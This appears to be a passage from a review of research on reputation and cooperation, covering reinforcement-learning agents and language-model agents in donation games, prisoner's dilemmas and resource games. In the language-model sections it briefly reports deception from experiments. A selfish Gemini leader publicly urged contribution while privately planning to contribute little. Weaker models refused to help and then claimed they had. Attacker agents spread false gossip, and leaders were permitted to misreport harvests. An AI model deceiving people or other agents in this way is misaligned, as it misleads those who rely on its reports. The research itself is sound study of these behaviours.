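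Both types can persist only if reciprocal agents make up for what opportunists gain at the end. Nothing in Ben's game lets them do this, so they would decline there, at a rate that depends on how long people stay. A self-interested Ben's 6-point lead is 12 percent of his earnings over five meetings but only 1.3 percent over 50, which is much easier to offset. This fits the prediction of Guttman's 1996 model that people cooperate more in societies where they seldom move away.

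## Agents that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement learner changes its own behaviour, whereas each agent in the evolutionary models keeps its rule or preference for life and only the mix of agents changes. The learner tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and comes to prefer the actions that brought higher rewards. The rule it learns for what to do in each situation is called its policy.

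Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, stores an estimated value Q for every action in every situation. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally takes a random one in case an estimate is wrong. It then updates the estimate for the action it took:

new Q = old Q + β × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here β sets how fast the estimates change, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

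In this case, many such learners play the running example with strangers, both partners choose, and records are hidden. At first everyone acts at random, so a partner helps half the time. Refusing then earns 7.5 points on average and helping earns 1.5. As the learners shift towards refusing, everyone earns less, but refusing still earns 6 points more than helping. Eventually they all refuse and earn nothing, even though each has estimated its own options correctly.

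Learners often refuse to help even when visible records give them a reason to. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) identify two causes in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. Each learner treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings, so it doesn't allow for how they might change. The others also behave erratically early in training. A good record brings no benefit until some agents reward it, and by then most learners may have stopped trying to earn one.

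Some apparent cooperation between learners is a mistake that persists because they explore too little to find out that refusing would earn each of them more. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* shows that two Q-learners in a one-shot donation game can keep helping most of the time if they start with optimistic estimates and choose at random less than 1 − √(c/b) of the time, a threshold of about 37 percent in the running example.

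### Giving learners social preferences

Two 2020 studies tried to prevent this drift by changing the learners' rewards. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues) gave each learner a social value orientation (SVO) angle. The learner's reward was its own payoff minus a penalty that grew as the split between its payoff and the others' average payoff moved further from that angle. Taken literally, this formula slightly lowers the reward of an agent at 0° whenever others earn anything, whereas a self-interested agent's reward would depend only on its own payoff.

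The agents trained in populations of 30 and played in groups of five in two video-game worlds. In HarvestPatch, agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch dies once an agent eats its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while at least one agent is away cleaning a polluted river. The table gives each group's total reward and its equality, which is 1 if every agent earned the same and 0 if one agent earned everything.

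| Angles in the population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In populations made up only of altruists, every agent wanted the others to have the apples, so most did the work and a few specialised in eating. Mixed populations shared the rewards more evenly, and in both games they had a higher median reward than uniform populations.

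McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. They didn't train a uniform population at 75°, the average at which mixing seemed to help most. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, the mixed ones did only slightly better, and the results varied a lot between runs. The angles in the mixed populations also had a standard deviation of at most 11°, so a population averaging 75° contained hardly any selfish agents. A high average angle seems to have mattered more than the mixture.

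Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, aimed to train agents that would reciprocate even when they had no social preferences. Baker randomly varied which agents shared rewards, and how much, in each training game. Each agent received only a noisy signal of these relationships, so it had to judge from a partner's behaviour whether the partner shared rewards with it. Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, where no agents shared rewards. Baker cites a similar idea from Kreps and colleagues, that doubt about a partner's preferences gives players a reason to cooperate.

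The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs equivalent to a donation game at c/b = 0.5. Ordinary selfish learners ended up always defecting. Agents trained with uncertain preferences cooperated with each other and punished a partner that always defected.

Baker also tested whether the agents tracked reputations. In groups of three, two agents played each round while the third watched. One agent only watched until the last round, when it played a partner that had either always cooperated or always defected. It defected much more often against the defector. Selfish learners didn't learn to do this, and neither did agents trained with shared rewards but no uncertainty.

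In a harder test, an agent watched a good partner and an agent that always defected play each other, and had to remember which was which. It cooperated more with the good partner, by up to 60 percent in some runs, but was far from perfect. It favored the good partner only if its training had included uncertainty and frequent games against older versions of the agents. Baker later found that reputation tracking emerged more reliably when training also included antisocial preferences.

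Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) returned to mixed angles, but much of the later work was about reputation, including whether learners respond as people do to being identifiable and whether they can build a reputation system themselves.

### When group members can be identified

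In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), McKee, Hughes and colleagues had 120 people and 120 learning agents play a version of Cleanup in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the others all had the same colour and people saw only their own contribution.

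People cleaned significantly more when they were identifiable, and their groups collected more apples. So did the learning agents, but their reward formula almost guaranteed this. Besides apples, each agent received

−α × (how far it fell below the group's average cleaning) − β × (how far it rose above it)

where α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent that cleaned 10 units less than average lost 27 points, while one that cleaned 10 units more lost only 1.8. In the anonymous condition the agents received corrupted information about contributions, so this motive could no longer guide them.

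The way the groups organised the work is stronger evidence for the model. Like people, identifiable agents took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, even though the reward formula has no term for taking turns. Groups that took turns more also earned more.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) returns to this experiment and offers an explanation. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarcer unless another player takes over, so players can easily learn when it is their turn. Territories are harder to discover by accident, because five agents moving at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate areas.

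Hughes and colleagues also argue that earlier models, including those of McKee and colleagues (2020) and Baker, would not predict that anonymity does harm, because their agents care about how rewards are distributed and not about who receives them. This argument is convincing for agents with fixed SVO angles but less so for Baker's agents, which could hardly have passed the reputation tests without telling their partners apart.

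The human results don't show why players cleaned more. Players could give up 4 points to take 40 from somebody else, and colours made it easier to target a free-rider. People may have cleaned to avoid this direct punishment, to look good to the whole group, or because they could see others doing their share. Every learning agent had the same concern for its reputation, so the model doesn't show what would happen if some group members cared only about apples.

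### Two things learners must agree on

The Clean Up agents knew from the start that cleaning was good. Anastassacos and colleagues asked whether learners could work out for themselves what a reputation means. They identified two coordination problems:

- Agents must agree on how to act on a reputation. If the labels are 0 and 1, everyone could help those labelled 1 and refuse those labelled 0, or do the opposite. Either convention can work, but a mixture of the two can't.
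- Agents must agree on which behaviour earns which label.

In an experiment that isolated the first problem, a central observer assigned reputations by stern judging. Ten Q-learners met at random 200 times per training episode, and both partners chose whether to help. The learners cooperated no more than they did when the reputations were meaningless, although in theory cooperation is stable under stern judging in these conditions, and an evolutionary model predicts about 70 percent cooperation at b/c = 5. Even at b/c = 10, the learners reached only 40 percent cooperation.

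Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some learners with committed agents that always helped partners with good reputations and refused the rest. At b/c = 5, cooperation jumped once these agents made up 20 percent of the population, and the remaining learners adopted the same rule. The share needed was the same in larger populations. The condition r × q > c/b gives the same threshold, since c/b is 0.2 and everyone sees every reputation.

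Another experiment rewarded agents partly for how well their policy would do against a copy of itself. A defector does badly against its copy, so this encourages agents to cooperate, but it gives them no reason to favour one label over the other. Some populations split between the two conventions, and cooperation reached at most 75 percent. Combining this reward with only 5 percent committed agents raised cooperation to at least 90 percent.

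The second problem was much harder. When a randomly chosen learner judged each encounter, learners received no reward for judging well, and the population learned to defect. When half the population were committed reciprocators, cooperation among the learners reached only 30 percent. Adding the extra reward raised it to 80 percent.

The learning agents settled on image scoring three quarters of the time. This strategy depends on agents that refuse to help defectors even though refusing damages their own reputations, and here half the population was designed to do so.

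Combining committed agents with intrinsic rewards doesn't always increase cooperation. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) studied learners that were unsure how closely their interests aligned. In its more competitive games, adding intrinsic rewards lowered cooperation when at least half the agents were committed agents steering the others.

### Learning to judge as well as to act

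Four recent studies try to produce cooperation without committed reciprocators. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called LR2, and *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called COOPER. In both, agents learn how to judge others as well as how to treat them. *Gossip Agents* and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, both from autumn 2026, keep the rules of judgement fixed and study how agents learn to act on them.

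The table converts each game to its equivalent cost-to-benefit ratio.

| Study | Population | c/b | What agents learn from | Selfish or fixed-rule agents mixed in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 400 on a grid | 0.23 | Payoffs scaled by reputation | None | 98% cooperation |
| *Gossip Agents* | 15 in changing groups of five | 0.5 | Payoffs plus reputation | None | About 95% cooperation |
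| *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* | 100 meeting at random | 0.2 | Payoffs | None | Agents learn to help good partners |
| Song and colleagues | 10 in a social network | 0.6 | Payoffs | Fixed-rule agents in some tests | More cooperation than ordinary learners |

The two highest rates come from methods that reward a good reputation directly. In LR2, each agent plays with the same four neighbours, who rate it between 0 and 1. The agent receives part of its payoff in full and the rest multiplied by its average rating, so a defector keeps less of what it gains. A second neural network learns to rate the neighbours. It learns from how the ratings affect the agent's own later payoffs, with a small penalty for disagreeing with other raters.

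Ren and colleagues also tested self-interested agents, which could see ratings but learned only from their payoffs. These agents cooperated 95 percent of the time at c/b = 0.09. At 0.23, they never cooperated, while agents with the full method did so almost always. Visible ratings were therefore enough at the lower ratio, but at the higher one agents also had to value their ratings for their own sake. The running example has a ratio of 0.4, which makes cooperation harder than in either case. Ren and colleagues trained the self-interested agents only in separate populations, so it is unknown whether a few of them would undermine cooperation among agents with the full method.

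Song and colleagues point out that multiplying payoffs by reputation magnifies losses as well as gains. If half the payoff depends on the rating, an agent that helps and gets nothing back loses 6 points with a perfect rating but only 3 with a rating of 0. Early in training, when many partners still refuse to help, this punishes the agents with the best reputations most.

*Gossip Agents* avoids the problem by adding the reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to the payoff. Agents judge a partner badly if it defects when they cooperate, but they don't judge mutual defection. This resembles Heller and Mohlin's safest form of observation, which shows only how an agent treated cooperators. Agents then average their opinions with those of others within a certain distance.

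How far opinions travelled hardly affected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The study attributes this to each agent meeting four others per round and soon knowing most of the population first-hand. Another possible explanation is the reward itself, since defecting against cooperators earns 1 extra point per round but a drop in reputation from 1 to −1 takes away 2. Once most others cooperate, an agent should therefore cooperate even if nobody would ever treat it differently for defecting.

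Gossip mattered more in Harvest, a game about overharvesting apples in which agents can temporarily knock each other out. Ten agents without reputations ended with about 50 apples each, while agents with reputations ended with more than 110. Wider gossip made the harvest more sustainable and led agents to aim a larger share of their knockouts at those with bad reputations. But when everyone shared opinions, earnings became less equal, perhaps because an agent with a bad reputation became everyone's target and couldn't recover. All the agents cared about their reputations and passed on their opinions truthfully, so the study provides little evidence about populations with selfish agents or liars.

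### Can payoffs alone be enough?

A learner in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* receives only its own payoffs, so it is self-interested in the sense used here. Agents see a partner's reputation with probability q and treat a partner whose reputation they can't see as good. A good reputation pays off only in the next round, and the learner values that later reward at γ times its size. If everyone else helps only partners they consider good, it therefore keeps helping when

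γ × q > c/b

This is Nowak's condition, adjusted for the learner's patience. In the running example with γ = 0.9, q must exceed 0.44. The condition was much easier to meet in the simulation, where γ = 0.999, q = 0.9 and c/b = 0.2.

The agents stopped refusing everyone partly because they update from small batches of encounters. Small batches vary more than large ones, and this random variation can push the agents' estimates away from defection. The built-in refusal of bad partners probably helped too. It settled Anastassacos and colleagues' first coordination problem in advance by fixing what the labels meant, so that a bad one always brought punishment. If only a share r of the population punished bad reputations, the condition would become γ × r × q > c/b, and at least 22 percent would have to punish them in this simulation.

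COOPER also learns from payoffs, but it has to discover what a reputation means. One part updates the agent's opinions using neighbours' gossip, and another updates them using the agent's own last two encounters with a partner. A third part uses these opinions to decide whether to help. All three learn to increase the agent's payoff, but training also moves the gossip part's output towards the neighbours' average opinion.

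Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the others refused by default but helped anyone whose reputation exceeded 0.5. Their opinion of an agent started at 0 and rose by 0.25 with each act of help, so without gossip the COOPER agent had to help one of them three times before it received any help. It learned to do this, and its good ratings of those who then helped it spread through the network. The others began helping each other too.

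In a mixed population of two unconditional helpers, two of these default refusers and five agents that copied their partner's last move, the COOPER agent learned to help the refusers and copiers reliably. It refused the unconditional helpers slightly more often, but didn't exploit them fully because the other agents would have found out. This is how a self-interested agent should behave when others can see its record.

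Song and colleagues call the agents that refuse by default "ALLD", short for "always defect", but these agents don't always defect, because they reward a good reputation. The tests therefore show that a self-interested learner can learn to build a reputation strategically when enough others respond to reputations, but they don't show how it would fare among agents that never help anyone.

When all ten agents used COOPER, they cooperated more than ordinary learners did, but their behaviour wasn't clearly reciprocal. In fully connected networks, agents tended to refuse partners they had previously helped and help those they had refused, which looks more like alternating than rewarding good conduct. Removing gossip lowered cooperation considerably, and removing the agents' own experience eliminated it.

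Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, come closer to showing how persistent defectors would affect cooperation. They divided a population into a majority and a minority, with public reputations and rules that could treat the two groups differently. In their stability analysis, the minority couldn't sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority defected, but a defecting minority didn't force the majority to defect. In their simulations, Q-learners could reach cooperation that treated both groups fairly, but under fewer rules of judgement than in the analysis. When helping brought only a small benefit, the learners reached it only if some agents were cooperative at the start.

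## Agents that run on language models

The learners described so far got their behaviour from rewards in the game. A language model starts the game with habits from its training, and researchers change its behaviour mainly by changing its instructions. They can tell a model in one sentence that its record is public, then see whether it cooperates more.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, did this with five small, downloadable models. Three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, are instruction-tuned models and gave only a short justification.

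The models played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator earned none. Before choosing, a model saw the image score of its opponent, a stranger, on a scale from −5 to +5, and the recent choices that the score was based on. In half of the trials, the model was told in the prompt that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half it was told that its choice was anonymous.

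| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners, compared with low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation with no information about the partner | 60% | 20% |

Both kinds of model rewarded a good score, but telling them that they had an audience made little difference. Among the Zurich students, making a donor's score public raised helping by 37 points. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because each trial lasted one round and the future opponents didn't exist, so a good score couldn't benefit a model, whereas it earned the students money. The last row of the table is only a rough guide, because only ten of the 1,010 trials lacked information about the partner.

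When their choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more often against partners with a score of +5 than against those with +4. This may be exploitation, because a self-interested agent gains most by defecting against the partner most likely to cooperate. With these payoffs, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

Jung and colleagues also had the models play 30 rounds against programmed opponents, some generous and some designed to exploit cooperators. Among the three reasoning models, Qwen cooperated 53 points more with the generous opponents than with the exploitative ones, DeepSeek 33 points more, and Olmo only 2 points more, so averages for reasoning models hide large differences. Gemma also made little distinction, and Llama cooperated 12 points more with the exploitative opponents.

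Qwen's written reasoning showed one reason why it often defected even against generous opponents. It assumed that the opponent would cooperate with some fixed probability p, calculated that cooperating earned 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. Many reinforcement learners make the same mistake of treating other agents as a fixed part of the environment. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total, Qwen's gap between generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 points. The reminder didn't help Llama.

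### Resilient cooperators among copies of a model

Mao and colleagues found that people who refuse to defect first can stabilise cooperation among those who would. Jung and colleagues tested this in societies of five copies of the same model. Every pair played ten rounds, and the copies could not recognise each other from earlier games. In some societies, Jung and colleagues instructed two of the five copies to forgive occasional defections and not to defect near the end. The table shows how this affected the three copies without these instructions.

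| Model | Change in cooperation among the uninstructed copies |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | +12 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +1 point |
| Gemma-3-12B | −9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 points |

Qwen and DeepSeek, which had responded most to how opponents treated them, also gained the most from cooperative partners. The declines for Gemma and Llama are harder to explain. Forgiving partners punish defection less, which could encourage it, but these two models had behaved almost the same toward generous and exploitative opponents, so they seem unlikely to have responded to forgiveness.

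### Reputation and its alternatives

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and compared reputation with other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. They used six agents: one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and two from Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Developers have since released stronger models. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its own points, so these agents were meant to be self-interested.

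The agents played four games: a prisoner's dilemma with c/b = 0.5, a trust game, a three-player common project, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower one earns a bonus. Tewolde and colleagues ran each game with no mechanism and with each of the following:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see what happened in the partner's last three rounds.
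- **Reputation with deeper history:** they also see how the partner's past partners had behaved, and those partners' partners.
- **Mediation:** a player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows, such as "cooperate if everybody delegates, otherwise defect".
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

A score of 0 means that agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

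| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection among the agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation with deeper history | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every agent except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first.

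Contracts work even when records are hidden. In the running example, Ada and Ben could agree that whoever refuses to help gives the other 7 points. Refusing then saves 6 points but loses 7, so both help, even if they never meet again and nobody hears about it. But somebody has to enforce the contract, just as somebody has to run the mediator, whereas reputation and repetition need only information.

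### Why reputation did worse than theory allows

Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested players can sustain full cooperation under all of these mechanisms, and that a continuation probability of 0.8 and three rounds of history are enough in their games. The scores are consistent with the proof because universal defection is also an equilibrium under reputation, and the proof doesn't establish which equilibrium a group will reach.

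The score was low partly because the agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A blank record therefore drew the most cooperation, but an agent had one only in its first round. The agents did punish bad records, defecting between 80 and 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. Tewolde and colleagues analysed the agents' stated reasons and found that the agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of decisions under reputation, while reciprocity did not appear.

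In the common project and the traveler's dilemma, all the agents except the two Gemini agents also free-rode or undercut their partners in at least half of first rounds. Their next partners saw the defection and defected in response, which put a defection on the partners' records too.

Deeper history should help agents judge a defection, because it shows whether the other player deserved it. Here it lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.23, although that difference is small compared with the variation between games. Agents also cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds, so they may have handled long histories poorly. More strangely, they cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue. A reputation is worth less in that case, so an agent that had worked out its value would have cooperated less.

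The payoffs were demanding as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gives up 1 point to give its partner 2, and another round follows with probability 0.8. If a share r of partners cooperate only with agents that have good records, always cooperating beats never cooperating when

0.8 × r × 2 > 1

This requires r to be above 62.5 percent. When the same two agents interact repeatedly, each needs only its partner to reciprocate, so two reciprocating agents can ignore how everyone else behaves.

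People don't do much better at the same c/b. The students in Duffy and Ochs's experiment also cooperated far less with changing partners than with a fixed one, even when they saw the new partner's last choice. So the weak effect of reputation may not be mainly due to the use of language models.

### Selection among models

Tewolde and colleagues produced the last column of the table by running replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, starting from equal shares of the six agents. This process resembles users switching to whichever model earns them more.

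With no mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative agents, including GPT-4o, which had cooperated about half of the time in most games. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection removed the less cooperative agents, because agents that cooperated badly earned less. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator. The result for repetition is the most encouraging, since repetition needs no enforcer. In these calculations, selection changed how common each model was but not how it behaved.

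Tewolde and colleagues could not do the same calculation for reputation, because it requires each agent's payoff against each possible set of partners, and under reputation an agent's payoff depends on the whole population. It is therefore unknown whether selection among these models would lead to more or less cooperation under reputation.

### Gossip among self-interested models

Reputation worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where nine self-interested agents played the donation game with a c/b of 0.2. No two agents met more than once, and only the recipient saw what the donor did. When gossip was allowed, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones that included praise and criticism. The table shows how often agents helped when the game had no known end.

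| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The three lowest figures in the last column varied a lot between the five runs.

Several differences from CoopEval probably contributed. Helpers gave up little and agents valued the next round at 99 percent of the present one, so an agent gained from a good reputation if at least about 20 percent of the others responded to it, compared with 62.5 percent in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. The agents in a group ran on the same model and presumably interpreted messages in much the same way. They also received a judgement in words, whereas CoopEval's agents had to interpret a log.

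When *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the instructions explained which was good. Agreeing on what a signal means is the first of the two coordination problems that Anastassacos and colleagues identified, and ordinary language mostly solves it. Even with the explanation, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

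When the agents knew how many rounds there would be, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip, as backward induction predicts. Some of the other models kept helping. People usually cooperate until near the end of such games, so the reasoning models' behavior was closer to the theory than to human behavior.

These results count against the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. The reasoning models in this study helped when doing so benefited them and refused when it didn't. In two comparisons, switching reasoning on or off in the same model made little difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated 100 percent of the time with reasoning on and 94 percent with it off, and Gemini 3 Flash earned similar scores in CoopEval either way.

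Gossip also worked despite some dishonesty. In one test, two attackers always refused to help, praised each other and criticised everyone else. On most models, the ordinary agents earned more than the attackers because they compared the messages with their own experience. In another test, donors could report their own actions. Agents on weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which lowered their payoffs in the long run.

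### When agents can choose their partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave agents the additional option of avoiding bad partners. Their main experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with prosocial instructions and some with self-interested ones. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, added a number between −1 and 1, and decided whether to deal with that partner again. Agents could also gossip.

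In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents ended up cooperating at these rates:

| What agents could do | Cooperation in the last five rounds |
|---|---|
| Form reputations and gossip | 93% |
| Form reputations only | 90% |
| Gossip only | 46% |
| Neither | 9% |

Gossip added little once agents kept their own assessments. In another of the study's scenarios, about 90 percent of the gossip was positive, which made it a poor way to expose defectors. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut their links to agents with bad reputations, so exclusion may explain much of the cooperation.

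The experiment is weaker evidence about self-interested agents. Some agents had prosocial instructions from the start. Ren, Fu and colleagues also had each agent write an assessment of its own reputation, to encourage good behaviour. Agents might therefore have cooperated because the prompts kept reminding them of their reputations, even where a good reputation earned no extra points.

### How models judge other people's conduct

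A model can also act as the observer who judges a donor's refusal to help. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2, to label a donor good or bad after the donor had helped or refused someone. They used 43,200 prompts with different names, topics and wordings.

Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Their judgements differed when the recipient was bad. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer and larger models were generally closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging.

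Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 in which everyone used the same rule, b/c was 5 and everyone agreed about reputations.

| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

The ranking of the models changed when agents held private opinions instead of sharing public reputations. Among the models shown, Llama 3.3 70B's way of judging led to the most cooperation when reputations were public but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged much like an image scorer, and its rule led to moderate cooperation in both cases. These results agree with the earlier theory that stern judging fails once observers disagree.

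If many people consulted the same model, however, they might disagree less. Under Kawakatsu and colleagues' formula, agents in the running example need to consult a shared source about 48 percent of the time. A popular model could be that source if everyone gave it the same facts and it answered consistently. Some models, such as Grok 2, gave verdicts that changed a lot with the wording and the setting, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's hardly changed. Almost all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested. A shared source would spread such a bias to everyone who used it.

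Instructions can change how a model judges, but not always in the intended direction. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, which produces less cooperation than standing does when reputations are public. More recent models may also tend towards image scoring, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged roughly like image scorers in Wei and colleagues' three-player game.

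### Groups with different social value orientations

The centipede experiment showed that a model can follow a description of someone's social value orientation (SVO), so researchers can assemble groups with any mix of SVO angles. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen had five copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash run a simulated settlement on Mars, with SVO angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. Each copy divided its time between maintaining the settlement and collecting points for itself.

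The player at −15° spent about 3 units of time per round on maintenance and finished with 10 points on average, while the player at 60° spent about 7 units and finished with 4 points. The settlement survived in 81 percent of games. It failed in the games where the players with high angles contributed less than usual. Without a planning meeting each round, the survival rate fell to 71 percent.

Slumbers and colleagues also made one player the leader, and groups survived less often when the leader had a high angle, meaning it was more generous. They suggest this is because a selfish leader urges others to contribute, while a generous one already contributes nearly as much as it can. In one game, a selfish leader with an angle of −15° told the others that the settlement's health came first, but privately planned to contribute as little as possible.

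Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found the opposite with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their main setting, eight agents harvested from a shared stock that regrew between rounds, and a leader proposed a policy. These are the results for GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leader | Total harvest | Groups whose stock lasted all six rounds |
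|---|---|---|
| Always prosocial | 221 | 90% |
| Always altruistic | 182 | 80% |
| Elected each round | 179 | 63% |
| Always individualistic | 165 | 40% |
| None | 118 | 0% |
| Always competitive | 101 | 0% |

A leader's policy guided everyone's harvest in this game, so a selfish leader could do more damage than on Mars, where leaders had no formal power. Agents mostly voted for prosocial and altruistic candidates. Groups that held elections did worse than groups with a permanent prosocial leader, but elections kept them from being stuck with a competitive one.

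Immediately after each harvest, only the leader saw how much each agent had taken, and the leader wrote the report for the others. Depending on one agent to reveal everyone's record is a weakness, but when Faulkner and colleagues allowed agents to deceive, the total harvest under elected GPT-4o leaders fell only slightly, from 179 to 168.

In both studies the researchers chose the mix of types. Without assigned types, copies of a model vary much less than people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human average. On a regular grid, people cooperated 37 percent of the time and Llama 4 agents 29 percent, but the standard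 deviation between individuals was 17 points for people and 7 points for Llama 4 agents.

A population of copies therefore doesn't contain the human mixture of reciprocal and self-interested agents, even when its average is close to the human one. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a fifth of the agents choose at random, which brought some of the group's fluctuations closer to the human data, but the remaining agents still didn't respond to their neighbours as people do.

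### What a record attaches to

In all these experiments, an agent keeps one identity for as long as its reputation matters, but a deployed agent has no obvious single identity. Suppose Ben's shopping agent breaks a promise to Ada's agent. One company developed the model, another operates the shopping service for thousands of customers, and the copy that dealt with Ada's agent may have existed for only one purchase. The broken promise could go on the record of the model, the copy, the operator or Ben.

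The best choice depends on what the record is for. If Ada wants to predict how the agent will behave, she should look at whatever determines its behaviour. If she wants to give someone a reason to behave well, the record should belong to whoever controls the agent and gains from its dealings.

A record for the model does poorly on both counts. It reveals broad habits, such as GPT-4o's greater willingness to cooperate, but one added sentence changed how Qwen treated its opponents, and a persona changed Gemini's contributions severalfold. It also gives individual users little reason to care. Suppose n users share a record, and each act of help improves that record by 1/n as much as it would improve a personal one. In the running example, a user whose agent helps gives up 6 points and gets back r × q × 15/n, so helping pays only if

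r × q > n × 0.4

With two users, r × q must exceed 0.8. With three or more, no level of visibility is enough. Every user wants the model to have a good reputation, but each gains by letting others earn it.

An operator that collects the gains from all n agents doesn't have this problem. It gets the whole return of r × q × 15 from each act of help, so the ordinary threshold of 0.4 applies. A record for the operator therefore works well when the operator sets the agents' behaviour and takes the profit, as a shop does with its own sales agents, but badly for a general assistant whose customers give it conflicting instructions.

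A separate record for each copy is more precise, but a bad record is easy to escape by starting a new copy, as with any easily replaced pseudonym. New copies would therefore have to accept poor treatment for a while, and many would not exist long enough to benefit from doing so.

The remaining option is to attach the record to Ben, who chooses the instructions and keeps the goods. It would then follow him from one model to the next, but it would predict less if he changed models often, and it would reveal a lot about his life. Friedman and Resnick's proposal for free names that people can't replace fits this case quite well. Ben would have one private name in each marketplace, whichever agent he sent there. The issuer would still have to stop him from getting a second name through another operator.

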